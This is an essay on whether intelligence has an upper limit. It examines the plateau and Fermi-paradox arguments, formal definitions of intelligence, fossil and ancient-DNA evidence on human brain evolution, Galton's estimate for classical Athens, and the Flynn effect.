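# Is there a ceiling on intelligence? What human evolution and the absence of aliens suggest about brains and machines

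## What a ceiling on intelligence could mean

A ceiling on intelligence is an upper limit on how capable a mind can be. Some writers think this limit is not far above the best human minds. Two observations seem to support them. Human intelligence appears not to have changed for thousands of years, and astronomers have found no trace of any species far more intelligent than ours. If these writers are right, neither further evolution nor better computers will produce a superintelligence, meaning a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of thinking.

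The plateau argument starts from human history:

1. Human intelligence has not risen for thousands of years.
2. Throughout that time, natural selection favoured greater intelligence.
3. A trait that selection favours keeps rising until it reaches a limit.
4. Whatever limits human brains also limits every other kind of mind.

Therefore no mind can be much more intelligent than the best humans.

The silence argument starts from the Fermi paradox, the apparent conflict between the size and age of the universe and the lack of any sign of other civilizations. Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It* traces the name to a lunch at the Los Alamos laboratory, where the physicist Enrico Fermi came back to a colleague's joke about aliens. The argument runs:

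1. The universe is large and old enough for many intelligent species to have arisen before ours.
2. If intelligence could rise far above the human level, some of those species, or their machines, would have got there.
3. Minds of that kind would spread between the stars or build things large enough for us to see.
4. We see nothing of the sort.

Therefore intelligence cannot rise far above the human level.

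A ceiling on intelligence is only one possible explanation for why we have found no sign of aliens. The economist Robin Hanson coined the term "Great Filter" for whatever stops dead matter from giving rise to civilizations that spread between the stars. The filter could act at any step in that process, from the origin of life onward. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) uses the term more narrowly, for something that ends technological civilizations early.

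### Five kinds of limit

Both conclusions follow if the premises are true and the word "limit" keeps one meaning throughout. It can have at least five.

- A physical ceiling is the most intelligence that the laws of physics allow for a given amount of matter, energy and time.
- A biological ceiling is the most intelligence that a brain built from neurons could have.
- An evolutionary resting point is the level at which natural selection stops raising intelligence, whether or not higher levels are possible.
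- A task ceiling is the best possible performance on one task, such as perfect play in chess.
- Diminishing returns mean that each further gain in intelligence costs more, or achieves less, than the one before. They can go on forever without any top level.

No brain can exceed the physical ceiling, and no species can settle above the biological one. But a species may stop far below what neurons allow, and neurons may fall far short of what physics allows. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* is about the biological ceiling, specifically whether physics keeps the human brain from evolving into a more powerful thinking machine. *Plenty of Room Above Us* calls the human level a "narrow, accidental, temporary marker" and attributes it to the slow firing of neurons and the width of the primate birth canal. Slow firing limits any brain made of neurons, while the narrow birth canal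 limits only one lineage of mammals.

The point where evolution stops raising intelligence is easily confused with a limit on what minds can exist. James Miles, in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, argues that once language and culture let humans cooperate in very large groups, natural selection had nothing left to work on, so the pressure to get smarter ended. Miles concludes that minds much smarter than ours cannot exist anywhere in nature. But every step of the argument concerns selection, so it could establish at most where evolution stops. It gives no reason why a designed machine should stop at the same place.

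Two familiar games show how much these senses of "ceiling" can differ. In noughts and crosses, perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, and a child can learn it in an afternoon. Humans have reached the task ceiling, but we can't infer anything from this about the limits of brains. Chess also has a best possible line of play, since the game is finite, but it has too many positions for anyone to have worked that line out. Computers play well above the best humans, so something other than the task ceiling limits human players. If the ratings of the top chess programs are now levelling off, as Howey observes in *Is Intelligence Asymptotic?*, the programs may be approaching perfect play.

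Weather forecasting has a different kind of limit. Small errors in the measured state of the atmosphere grow with time. If they doubled every two days, halving the initial error would add two days of useful forecast, and adding ten days would require measurements thirty-two times as accurate. Forecasts would then have diminishing returns but no ceiling. In the real atmosphere, however, the smallest disturbances grow faster, and meteorologists commonly put the outer limit of day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks. Past that point, a perfect reasoner with the same measurements would do no better than a mediocre one. Raye's *Universal Limits on Intelligence* makes the related claim that turbulence, ecology and history allow no shortcut that a cleverer mind could find.

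Chip research is an economic example of diminishing returns. An essay by Hemanth Asirvatham and Elliott Mokski, carried in Chinese in Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI员工长文* (2026), cites work by the economist Nick Bloom and colleagues on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Keeping that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, but chips have kept improving.

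A natural limit on intelligence is different from a cap that people choose as policy. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders proposed such a cap in November 2026, when they asked AI labs to agree on limits on superintelligence.

### Why some limit must exist

A physical ceiling on intelligence almost certainly exists. A region of finite size and energy can take only a finite number of distinct physical states, so only finitely many different machines fit within a given budget of matter, energy and time. On any test, some machine among them must score highest. The novelist Hugh Howey reaches the same conclusion less formally in *Limits of Knowledge*. He argues that silicon, sunlight and the heat that the Earth can absorb are all finite, so AI progress must eventually level off in an S-shaped curve.

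This leaves open where the curve flattens, and Howey only guesses. Howey suggests that humans may already have accomplished 80% of everything there is to accomplish intellectually, but allows that the figure could be 20% or 1%. Howey also thinks the most advanced AI will probably be only slightly more capable than we are, but elsewhere expects machines to stop at "some multiple" of the human level. The early part of an S-curve looks much like the early part of a curve that never bends, so past progress cannot settle the question. Howey also conflates how much there is to know with how able a mind is. Two minds could acquire the same finite stock of knowledge even if one took a week and the other took ten thousand years.

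A reader replied to Howey that the available matter and energy are too large to give a useful bound, and the known physical limits support this. *sway's shortform* reproduces an older text that rates brains by the logarithm of the bits they process per second per kilogram of mass. The worst imaginable brain, one neuron with the mass of the universe that takes the age of the universe to process a single bit, scores −70. The physicist Hans Bremermann's quantum-mechanical limit puts the top at about +50, or 10^50 bits per second per kilogram. This limit applies to processing rather than intelligence, since a badly designed brain with a high score could still be stupid. The open question is therefore how far above humans the ceiling lies, and physics alone leaves an enormous range.

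### Two definitions of intelligence

The plateau argument mostly relies on psychologists' notion of intelligence. In 1904 Charles Spearman found that children who scored high on one mental test were likely to score high on the others, and he extracted a common factor from the results, which psychologists now call *g*. IQ tests aim to measure something close to *g*, but an IQ is a relative score. Test-makers set the average of a reference group at 100 and score each person by distance from that average. If a whole population became brighter and the test-makers updated their norms, its average would still be 100. Miles's prediction that intelligent aliens will have an average IQ of around 100 has the same problem, because any species that wrote its own tests could set its average at 100.

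The silence argument needs a definition that can cover aliens and machines. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, supplied one: intelligence is an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned it into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that takes the history of what has happened so far and picks the next action. A program qualifies, and so does a person pressing buttons.
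- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. A game of chess is one example.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
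- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count for more.
- Υ(π), the total, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores very low on this measure. It earns a high reward in chess, a complex environment with little weight in the score, and almost nothing elsewhere. A crude learning program scores higher by keeping a table of which actions have earned rewards and usually repeating the best one.

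No agent can score above 1 on the measure, because no environment gives a total reward of more than 1 and the weights of all environments add up to no more than 1. Legg and Hutter say the highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter devised. At each step, AIXI calculates how likely every environment in E is, given its simplicity and the history so far, works through all possible futures, and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that any practical test has to approximate the measure for the same reason.

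In this framework, a ceiling exists by definition, but this reveals little about how far away it is. Legg and Hutter could not say where humans fall, and suspected that the human score might not be high, since much of the brain specializes in handling the human senses. A bounded score also does not mean bounded power. Any one complex environment carries so little weight that two agents with nearly equal total scores could differ enormously in what they can do there. The weights can also be disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects using Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, to justify giving simple environments more weight. Other weights would rank some agents differently, but the scores would still have an upper bound.

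### Whether intelligence is a quantity

All of this assumes that there can be more or less intelligence. In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, Mike Brock (2026) objects that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in amounts. Brock uses a test from the psychologist Joel Michell, under which an attribute is a quantity only if its instances can be both ordered and added, so that one amount consists of smaller amounts. Length passes this test, but IQ fails because its scale has no zero, so a score of 140 does not mean twice as much intelligence as a score of 70. Brock compares IQ to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which scratches which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

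*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* makes a related point about AI, which can be superhuman in one domain and subhuman in another. It accepts general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, but argues that no single number can measure it without arbitrary choices. By contrast, Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* argues that intelligence need only exist as other fuzzy concepts do, as a bundle of useful correlations. For example, we can correctly say that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than somebody's grandmother without a theory of what strength is.

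Much of the dispute over ceilings survives Brock's objection because it only requires ranking levels of intelligence. A machine that equalled the best humans at every intellectual task and beat them at many would be above the human level on any sensible definition. The ceiling on a task can be defined by its scoring rules alone. But claims about the distance between levels, such as "slightly more capable" or "twice as smart", have no fixed meaning until someone names a unit.

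Whether intelligence shows diminishing returns depends partly on how it is measured. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources behind it, so each equal step in intelligence would require a constant multiple of the resources needed for the last. But one could just as well measure intelligence on a scale that rises in proportion to resources, and the same models would then show no diminishing returns. The claim becomes testable when it concerns something countable, such as problems solved per dollar.

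### The human range and the wider scale

The lack of a unit also matters for a well-known picture of how far intelligence could extend beyond ours. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) contrasts two scales. The everyday scale runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein, because other humans are the only minds we deal with socially. On the wider scale of possible minds, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein sit close together near the left end, and the line continues far to the right. Yudkowsky places Einstein and the village idiot so close because they have the same brain parts in nearly the same arrangement. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006, he objected that Einstein belonged "way off on the right".

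Yudkowsky spaces the points on the scale by brain design, while Hofstadter may have been thinking of achievement. Anatomy is an unreliable guide to ability, since humans also share most of their brain architecture with chimpanzees, which have built no cities. But if modest changes in design made such a large difference once, further changes might do so again. Yudkowsky concedes that placing superminds from science fiction at the right-hand end of the scale is no evidence that such minds are possible. A better reason to expect room beyond human intelligence is that the brain does some simple things badly. Even with trillions of synapses, most people struggle to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper.

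The human range also makes it unclear whose intelligence the plateau argument refers to. Peak intelligence, the ability of the most able individuals, can change separately from the average. Better nutrition might raise the average by helping those worst off, without changing the peak. A growing population will tend to contain more extreme individuals even if its average stays the same.

The intelligence of individuals also differs from the capability of a group. *Are You Smart?* (Tao, 2026) describes human intelligence as a "team sport", in which people think with the language and concepts of their culture and refine ideas together. A society can therefore go from stone tools to spacecraft while its members' brains stay much the same. This matters most for the silence argument, because anything an astronomer could detect from another star would be the work of a civilization, not a single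 mind. Miles accepts that aliens might be far ahead of us in technology without being individually more intelligent. The reader who answered Howey made a similar point about machines, arguing that a civilization of human geniuses thinking a hundred times faster than we do would be very powerful, even if none of them had a thought beyond human reach.

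## Skulls, ancient DNA and whether human brains have stopped changing

The plateau argument starts from the claim that human intelligence has not risen for thousands of years. Researchers can't test the intelligence of people who died long ago, so the biological evidence is indirect. Anatomists measure the inside of old skulls to learn how large brains were, and geneticists read DNA from old bones to learn which gene variants people carried.

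### How the brain grew

Hominins are humans and all their extinct relatives since the split from the chimpanzee line. Early hominins had brains little bigger than a chimpanzee's, and brain volume then tripled within about three million years.

| Group | Lived (years ago) | Brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Australopiths | 4 million to 2 million | about 400–500 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2.4 million to 1.6 million | 550–687 |
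| *Homo erectus* | 1.9 million to 110,000 | 600–1,250 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 700,000 to 300,000 | 1,100–1,400 |
| Neanderthals | 400,000 to 40,000 | 1,200–1,750 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 to the present | about 1,400 on average |

These figures measure the space inside the skull, which holds fluid and membranes as well as the brain. Scans of living people give lower brain volumes, about 1,260 cm³ for men and 1,130 cm³ for women.

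Brain size levelled off roughly 300,000 years ago. Skulls of that age from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, among the oldest that anthropologists assign to our species, held brains within the modern size range. Some of the earlier growth only kept pace with larger bodies. The trend could also reverse. *Homo floresiensis*, a small hominin that lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until at least 60,000 years ago, had a brain of about 417 cm³.

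The brain kept changing shape after its size had settled. Simon Neubauer and colleagues found in 2018 that the braincase of our species gradually grew rounder and reached its present form only between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Art, beads and new kinds of tools spread in much the same period, and geneticists have looked for a mutation that might explain them. The Harvard geneticist David Reich described a 2016 search by Swapan Mallick and colleagues in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution*. If one crucial mutation had spread to everybody, the DNA around it would trace back to a single ancestor who lived 100,000 or 200,000 years ago. Mallick's team found no stretch of DNA whose common ancestor lived more recently than 400,000 or 500,000 years ago. Reich added that many small genetic changes could have shifted together instead, and that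 this kind of search would miss them.

### Whether brains have shrunk

Some anthropologists think that human brains have become smaller since the last Ice Age. In 2021 Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues compiled data on nearly a thousand skulls and used statistics to estimate when the trend in brain size changed. They found that growth sped up around 2.1 million and 1.5 million years ago, and that brains began to shrink only about 3,000 years ago. They proposed that people in large societies share knowledge and decisions, so each person can manage with a smaller brain. They compared humans with ants, which also live in large cooperative groups.

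Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski replied in 2022 that the skulls could not support such a precise date. More than half came from the past century. Only about two dozen came from the period when the shrinkage supposedly happened, and from places as far apart as England, China and Mali. When Villmoare and Grabowski reanalysed the data, they found no decline. DeSilva's group reaffirmed the shrinkage in 2023 and invited more work on its timing and causes. Villmoare and Grabowski's objection looks strong against the date but weaker against the idea of some shrinkage since the Ice Age, because other skull collections also suggest it, though people's bodies became smaller too. Neither side thinks that brains have grown in the last 30,000 years.

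This is weak support for the plateau argument, because brain volume is a poor measure of ability. Most brain-scan studies find a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4 between volume and IQ, so volume can account for only 9% to 16% of the differences in IQ (the square of the correlation). Even that share may not be causal, because sibling studies disagree about whether the sibling with the larger brain tends to score higher. Men's brains are about 10% larger than women's on average, with no well-documented difference in IQ, so a shrinkage of the same size since the Ice Age might not have lowered intelligence.

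Comparisons between species also suggest that brain size is an imperfect guide to intelligence. A sperm whale's brain weighs about 8 kg, six times as much as ours, and Neanderthals had brains at least as large as those of people today. Crows and parrots solve difficult problems with very small brains. The number of neurons in the cortex and the speed of their connections seem to correlate with intelligence more closely than volume does, but neither can be determined from a skull.

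### Crabtree's theory of decline

Gerald Crabtree, a geneticist at Stanford University, proposed in two *Trends in Genetics* articles that human intelligence has fallen. Kelly summarises them in *Human Intelligence Peaked Millennia Ago, Scientist Speculates*. Crabtree estimates that intelligence depends on 2,000 to 5,000 genes. Every child is born with a few dozen new mutations, and occasionally one damages one of these genes. Crabtree argues that a hunter-gatherer who misjudged how to find food or shelter probably died, along with their children, so selection removed the harmful mutations. Farming and larger populations made such mistakes less deadly. Crabtree estimates that everyone alive now carries two or more harmful mutations in these genes that arose in the past 3,000 years, and that our species "perhaps reached a peak 2,000 to 6,000 years ago".

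Two replies appeared in the same journal in 2013, one by the neurogeneticist Kevin Mitchell and the other, *Our Robust Intellect*, by Alex Kalinka and colleagues. Both disputed that human intelligence is as fragile as Crabtree claimed, and argued that selection still removes harmful mutations from the genes it depends on. Selection can remove a mutation that wouldn't kill a hunter, because many genes that build the brain also build other organs, and people with severe intellectual disabilities have fewer children than average even in rich countries. Crabtree also had no measurements from the past. He predicted a decline by assuming a certain number of genes and a weakening of selection, and both assumptions are open to doubt.

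Even if Crabtree's theory were right, it would not support a ceiling near the human level. It implies that brains like ours once worked better than they do now, so the biological ceiling would be above our present level. It also contradicts the second premise of the plateau argument, that selection favoured greater intelligence throughout.

### How geneticists separate selection from migration

Until recently most geneticists thought that natural selection had changed humans little for several hundred thousand years. They reasoned that strong selection would have made some gene variants universal in Europe and absent in East Asia, or the reverse, and almost no such variants exist. A minority disagreed. In 2007 the palaeoanthropologist John Hawks and colleagues found hundreds of variants that seemed to have spread through selection within the last 40,000 years, and estimated that selection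 had affected about one gene in seven. Hawks recalls this work in *How human evolution has been speeding up*.

In April 2026, *Nature* published a much larger study from Reich's laboratory, *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*. Akbari, Perry and colleagues analysed DNA from 6,438 modern people and 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East who lived over a span of 18,000 years. The data for 10,016 of the ancient people were new.

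The main difficulty was migration. About 4,500 years ago, herders from the steppe north of the Black Sea moved into Europe and contributed 40% to 80% of the DNA of the people who lived there afterwards. This changed the frequency of almost every gene variant, whether or not the variant was useful. Anyone who simply compared Europeans before and after would mistake the effects of migration for natural selection.

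Reich compares the solution to studying an archipelago. Between the great migrations, small groups in places such as Britain, Hungary or Italy lived in relative isolation for a few hundred years. If a variant became slightly more common within each group, in many places and periods, chance and migration are unlikely to be the cause. The statistical model applies this idea to each variant:

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \alpha_j + s_j t_i + g_{ij}$$

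- p is the frequency of variant j in the population to which person i belonged. The left-hand side converts it to a scale on which steady selection produces a straight line.
- α is a constant for the variant, related to how common it is today.
- t is the date at which the person lived.
- s is the selection coefficient, the strength of the push on the variant in each generation.
- g is the part of the difference that the person's genetic similarity to everyone else in the sample can explain. It absorbs the effects of migration and of random drift.

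The test is whether the model fits significantly better when s can differ from zero, which would mean that knowing when a person lived adds information beyond knowing whom they were related to.

Height shows why the correction for relatedness matters. When Akbari and colleagues left it out, the genetic predictor of height appeared to have changed enormously, with odds against chance of more than 10^150 to one. When they included it, the change was no longer significant. They also simulated populations with a history like Europe's but no directional selection, and the method produced no false positives. The method was also stricter than earlier ones, confirming only 18 of 38 places in the genome where previous studies had reported selection, excluding a group of immune genes that is hard to analyse.

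Selection of this kind accounted for only about 2% of all the changes in gene frequency, but the team still identified 479 places in the genome with more than a 99% probability of selection, and projected at least 3,800 in total. Hawks points out that this would correspond to about one in six protein-coding genes, close to the 2007 estimate. The variants that spread included ones for lighter skin, resistance to leprosy and blood type B.

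### The rise in the score for intelligence tests

No single gene has much effect on how people do in intelligence tests. Researchers therefore use a polygenic score, which adds up many gene variants, each weighted by its association with a trait in living people. The weights come from studies of hundreds of thousands of volunteers. Akbari and colleagues calculated these scores for every ancient person in their sample and tested whether the scores rose or fell over time, again after allowing for relatedness.

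The genetic score for intelligence tests rose by 0.74 ± 0.12 standard deviations per ten thousand years, where a standard deviation measures how much the score varies among modern people. The scores for household income and years of schooling rose by 1.12 and 0.63. The team had to remove between 449 and 1,056 places in the genome before the results for these three traits stopped being statistically significant, so the rises did not depend on a few unusual genes. When the team used only the direction of each variant's effect and ignored its size, the intelligence score still rose, by 0.70 ± 0.13.

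Nearly all of this rise happened more than 2,000 years ago. The team estimated the trend in each period separately by moving a 2,000-year window through the data. Reich told the Dwarkesh Podcast that between 4,000 and 2,000 years ago the score rose by about two standard deviations per ten thousand years. At that rate it would have gained 0.4 standard deviations in those two millennia, more than half of the total. The team found no rise in the last 2,000 years. Reich had expected the opposite, if anything, since complex societies and industry might seem to reward this trait more.

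The score for brain volume showed no trend, although some of the variants linked to larger brains are also linked to longer schooling. If the rise in the test score reflects a real change in how brains work, that change happened without detectable selection for bigger brains. We therefore cannot determine from flat or falling skull measurements whether brains had stopped evolving.

The timing also counts against Crabtree's theory, since the supposed peak and the first part of the decline fall in the period when the score was rising fastest. This doesn't fully refute the theory, because polygenic scores rely mostly on variants that are common today, while Crabtree's theory concerns rare, recent mutations. The score could have risen while rare harmful mutations accumulated.

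The team worried that migration might still be skewing the result, so they ran two further checks. Both used years of schooling, for which more data exist, instead of the score for intelligence tests. For the first, they took the weights from studies of East Asians. Migrations within Europe could not have shaped the link between genes and schooling in China, yet the variants that go with longer schooling there had also become more common in ancient West Eurasia. The evidence was very strong, and schooling was the only one of 31 traits to pass all three of the team's tests at the strictest threshold.

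The second check compared the gene variants that parents passed on to their children with those they did not. This matters because a variant can appear to lengthen schooling merely because parents who carry it raise their children differently, and the comparison removes that effect. The check also pointed to a rise, but only weakly. If there had been no rise, each test would have had between a 1.6% and a 2.9% chance of producing a result at least as strong, which is weak evidence when researchers examine 34 traits. Together, the two checks make it hard to dismiss the rise as an artefact of migration, but they do not show what the variants did for the people who carried them.

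### What a higher score means

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, took the rise as roughly one standard deviation and inferred that the median had moved up to the 85th percentile. This is true of the score, but it would be a mistake to read it as a change in ability, because the score predicts ability only weakly. Suppose that the score explains 7% of the variance in test results, variance being the square of the standard deviation. The correlation between score and results is then the square root of 0.07, or about 0.26, and the expected change in results is:

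$$0.74 \times \sqrt{0.07} \approx 0.20 \text{ standard deviations}$$

IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points, so this comes to about 3 points. For someone at the old average, that is a move from the 50th percentile to the 58th, not to the 77th as the change in the score might suggest. The 7% is only an example. Jeanne Savage and colleagues reported in 2018 that their score for intelligence explained up to 5.2% of the variance in new samples. At 5.2%, the rise would be 2.5 points.

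The true genetic change could also be larger, because a score captures only part of the genetic influence on a trait. If common variants together explained 20% of the variance, and selection had acted on all of them as it did on those in the score, the total change would be 20/7 times as large, or about 8 points. Both figures assume that the variants had the same effects in the Bronze Age as they have in volunteers today, and there are good reasons to doubt this.

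One reason is that many of the variants in a score do nothing themselves. They lie close to a variant that matters, and parents usually pass on the two together. This link may be weaker or absent in a population with a different history, so a score can be a bad guide to real differences between populations, as Hawks explains. Scores are least reliable for comparing groups with long separate histories, such as the hunter-gatherers of Europe and the first farmers, who came from the Near East. Reich pointed out that the hunter-gatherers had an average score about three standard deviations below the modern mean, while the farmers were at about the modern mean. This gap is weak evidence that the hunter-gatherers were "apparently much duller than the farmers", as a writer quoted in *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* concluded from the preprint. The rise of 0.74 does not include the jump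 from hunter-gatherers to farmers, since the method removes the effects of migration.

Culture can also change a gene's effects. Suppose a variant helps children cope with a lack of iodine, which the developing brain needs. The variant would affect test results in a village without iodised salt but have no visible effect once everyone could buy the salt. Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna (2021), in *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability*, argue that culture can mask, unmask or even reverse genetic effects, so measurements from one society at one time may not hold elsewhere. The weights in the score come from modern industrial societies with schools, whereas hardly anyone in West Eurasia could read for most of the ten thousand years in question.

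Selection may not have acted on intelligence at all. The variants in the score overlap heavily with those that protect against obesity and diabetes, which were also spreading. Akbari and colleagues tried to separate the part of schooling that depends on cognitive ability from the part that depends on other qualities, such as persistence, but both had risen and the team could not tell them apart. Reich suspects that selection acted on a more general tendency to plan and to postpone things. The genetic predictor of schooling is also closely tied to how old women are when they have their first child, so selection may have alternated between favoring many children and favoring fewer with more care for each. The Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution* warns that the results "do not mean that Europeans evolved to be smarter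 or healthier".

That warning is right about what the study proves, but that doesn't mean cognition stayed the same. Variants associated today with better reasoning became more common over thousands of years, and one of the more natural explanations is that they affected how people thought. We don't know how large any such effect was, or perhaps even its direction.

### Other parts of the world

The study covers only West Eurasia, mainly because it has by far the most ancient DNA. *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson, 2026) used a different method to test 7,244 people from five regions. It found 24 clear signals of selection in Europe, four in East Asia, three in the Americas and none in South Asia or Africa. The differences mostly reflect how easily the method could detect selection in each region. Even in Europe it would have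 detected only about half of the strongly selected variants (those with a selection coefficient of 2%), and it was least likely to detect them in Africa. Many signals appeared in more than one region, which suggests that people in different places adapted to similar pressures.

In a preprint that Hawks describes, Alison Barton and colleagues applied the method of the *Nature* study to 1,800 genomes from eastern Eurasia and found 40 variants under selection. Evidence from Africa will be harder to get because DNA decays faster in warm climates. Nobody yet knows whether the score for intelligence tests rose, fell or stayed level in most of the world.

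The result is therefore not evidence that one population evolved to be more intelligent than another. *Andrew Sullivan on the ideological erosion of science* (Why Evolution Is True, 2024) points out that selection within one group does not show that differences between groups are genetic. The same change may have happened elsewhere, and Reich expects future studies to find that similar pressures acted on some of the same traits in many populations.

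### Whether intelligence stood still

The first premise of the plateau argument is usually a claim about recorded history, and the genetic evidence from West Eurasia is consistent with it for the last 2,000 years. Over the last ten thousand years, however, the genes changed. If the rise in the score reflected greater intelligence, people at the end of the Ice Age had not reached a limit, even though their brains were as large as ours.

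The score had not reached a ceiling when it stopped rising 2,000 years ago. A population reaches one when everyone carries the favourable variants, but people still differ widely in the score, so selection can still change it. In Iceland, the predictor of years of schooling fell by about 0.1 standard deviations in a single century because people with lower scores had more children. Reich thinks it highly likely that selection could move the average of any such trait again, though probably by making other traits worse.

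The flat stretch therefore looks more like an evolutionary resting point than a biological ceiling. It is also a problem for the plateau argument, which requires the trend to stay level while selection constantly favours greater intelligence. In the one region with enough data, the score rose while selection favoured it and levelled off when selection stopped favouring it.

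## Whether the best human minds have improved since antiquity

Skulls and ancient DNA are mostly evidence about population averages, but people who think that human intelligence has not changed are often thinking of the best minds. Aristotle founded formal logic in the fourth century BC, Archimedes worked out the volume of a sphere in the third, and it is hard to name anyone since who was obviously cleverer. Loeb (2017), in *Limits of Human Intelligence*, claims that the human range of innate intelligence has not changed significantly in about 5,000 years of civilization. If the best minds had kept improving, the argument goes, the great thinkers of antiquity should look mediocre by now.

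### Galton's Athenians

The Victorian statistician Francis Galton, in *Hereditary Genius* (1869), thought that the best minds had become worse. He estimated that the average Athenian of the fifth century BC stood almost two "grades" above the average Briton of his own day. His grades were equal steps of ability, running from A to G above the average. He calculated that one person in 4,300 reached F, which begins five steps up. On the bell curve that Galton assumed, that threshold is 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, so one grade is about 0.7 standard deviations and two grades are about 21 IQ points.

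Galton began with fourteen illustrious people whom Athens produced between 530 and 430 BC, among them Pericles, Socrates, Plato, Sophocles and the sculptor Phidias. Attica, the district around Athens, had about 90,000 free-born inhabitants. Galton allowed three generations to the century, counted only males, and assumed that half of them lived past 26. That left 67,500 men, or one illustrious person in 4,822, which is roughly the rarity of grade F. Galton judged that most of the fourteen were as able as a Briton of grade H, one step above G. He left out Socrates and Phidias because he thought Europe had never produced their equals. If an Athenian of grade F equalled a Briton of grade H, the whole Athenian curve lay two grades above the British one.

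The weak step is from fame to grade H, which rests on Galton's opinion of the people concerned. *Francis Galton and William Bateson on Classical Athens* (Rood, 2026) shows how arbitrary the grading was. Galton judged Toussaint Louverture, the leader of the Haitian revolution, to be one in a million among black people but only equal to a British F, and from such judgments he placed Africans two grades below the British. All five commanders on his list of Athenians were familiar from the ancient biographers Plutarch and Nepos, so Galton was partly measuring whom those two had chosen to write about.

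Galton also counted the two populations inconsistently. His follower Karl Pearson objected in *Life of Francis Galton* that Galton had left 400,000 slaves out of the Athenian total but kept labourers in the British one. If we count all 530,000 people in Attica, including resident foreigners, the fourteen become about one in 28,000 and the Athenian lead shrinks to about 1.4 grades. A reviewer had complained in 1870 that Galton ignored most of the population, and Galton reportedly conceded the next day that he should have written 1.5.

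The American sociologist Charles Horton Cooley made a more basic objection in 1897, in *Genius, Fame and the Comparison of Races*. Galton had judged Athens by its best century, so Cooley did the same for England and listed fourteen people born in the hundred years from 1550. They included Bacon, Hobbes, Milton and Newton, and Cooley doubted that many readers would think the Athenians outclassed them. England had perhaps 4.5 million people at the time, but Cooley suggested that no more than 2% of them, or 90,000, had opportunities for culture like those of a free Athenian, whose schooling lasted from the age of seven to sixteen. Galton's figure for Athens was also 90,000.

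Cooley also counted the famous painters of Italy by date of birth and found seven in the fourteenth century, thirty-eight in the fifteenth, twenty-three in the sixteenth and only a few afterwards. Titian, Michelangelo and Raphael were born within nine years of each other. The inherited ability of Italians cannot have risen and fallen that quickly, so the number of famous people in a period must depend heavily on something else. Cooley pointed to workshops that trained boys from the age of eight or ten, and to a public that cared about painting.

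Pearson noted that people usually quoted Galton's estimate to deny that the human mind had advanced, whereas Galton meant it as proof that a population could raise its level. Galton's reading was more logical. If the estimate were true, the limit of human ability would be well above the present level, as it would be if Crabtree's theory of decline were true.

### The rise in test scores

Average performance on intelligence tests rose quickly in the twentieth century. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. Test-makers keep resetting the average to 100, so researchers can see the rise only by giving the same people an old edition and a new one, or by giving one edition to successive generations. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* pooled 271 samples from 31 countries, covering almost four million people tested between 1909 and 2013. Overall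 scores rose by 0.28 points a year. Scores for solving unfamiliar problems rose by 0.41 points a year, while scores that depend on acquired knowledge rose by only 0.21.

At 0.28 points a year, the total gain from 1909 to 2013 is about 29 points. An average person of 1909 would have scored about 71 by the standards of 2013, and psychologists commonly use a score of about 70 as one criterion for intellectual disability. The letters and newspapers of 1909 make it implausible that half the population was intellectually disabled or close to it, so the tests were not simply measuring intelligence in the everyday sense.

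Most researchers attribute the rise to the environment, usually citing better nutrition, medical care and schooling. Genes change too slowly to explain it. The ancient-DNA results from West Eurasia correspond to a few IQ points over ten thousand years, while scores rose by as much in a decade or two during the Flynn effect.

Norway provides a more direct test, because it examined nearly all its young men for military service. Average scores rose across birth years up to 1975 and then fell. Men born in 1991 scored five points lower than those born in 1975, according to the World Economic Forum's *IQs are falling* (2018). Some researchers had feared that less able parents were having more children. In *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2019) describe comparing full brothers to check whether this explained the decline. Brothers get their genes from the same two parents,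 so a younger brother does not on average receive better or worse ones. If genes caused the trend, it should appear between families but not within them. After allowing for birth order and missing scores, the two economists found that the rise and fall were just as large between brothers as between families. Less able men were also not having more children.

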